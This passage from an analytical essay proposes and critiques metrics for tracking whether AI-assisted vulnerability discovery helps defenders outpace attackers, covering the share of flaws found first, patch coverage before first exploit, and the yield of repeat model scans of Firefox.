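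The numbers will also be small, as they were for the Glasswing firms, so chance could hide a real improvement. Makers tend to scan their most heavily attacked products first. Attacks on those might have fallen anyway after an unusually bad year, or stayed high because the products are attractive targets.

#### Share of flaws defenders found first

The obvious version of this measure divides the number of flaws defenders found first by the total number either side is known to have found. It rises whenever defenders report more flaws that no attacker wanted, and it leaves out flaws attackers have kept secret.

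Counting only flaws that attackers went on to use excludes the ones they didn't want, but the share of these flaws that were already public when attacks began can mislead. In Google's figures, that share rose from about 24% in 2025 to about 39% in the first eight months of 2026. It rose only because attacks on published flaws increased faster than zero-day attacks, which also increased, so the change doesn't by itself show that defenders were getting to more flaws first. The tracker should therefore report the number of zero-days next to the share.

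#### Fixes installed before the first exploit

For each flaw, the tracker could record the share of machines that had the fix when the first exploit appeared. This share depends on both how quickly defenders update and how quickly attackers develop exploits. If it is 80%, the fix arrived in time for most machines.

The result depends on what counts as the first exploit. OpenAI had working exploits for hundreds of Linux flaws before any fix existed, so if a working exploit counts, nobody was protected in time. Counting from the first attack makes more sense, but an attack may go unnoticed for months, which makes installation look faster than it was. Data on updates also come mostly from monitored machines, which are unlikely to include forgotten routers. Averages can also obscure these machines, so the tracker should separately report how many machines never get the fix.

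#### Yield of repeat scans

If defenders search the same program again with a better model and find fewer serious flaws, the supply of such flaws may be running out. But the searches have to be comparable. This year's searches of Firefox were not, because they used different methods and perhaps different budgets, and the code changed between them.

A better test would give an old and a new model the same budget and run both on the April version of Firefox and on the latest one. Flaws that only the new model finds in the April version would show how much of Mozilla's work comes from better models. Flaws that appear only in the latest version probably came in with new code, so they would show how much comes from Mozilla's own programmers. The test still couldn't reveal flaws that both models miss, so finding no flaws wouldn't prove that Firefox had none.
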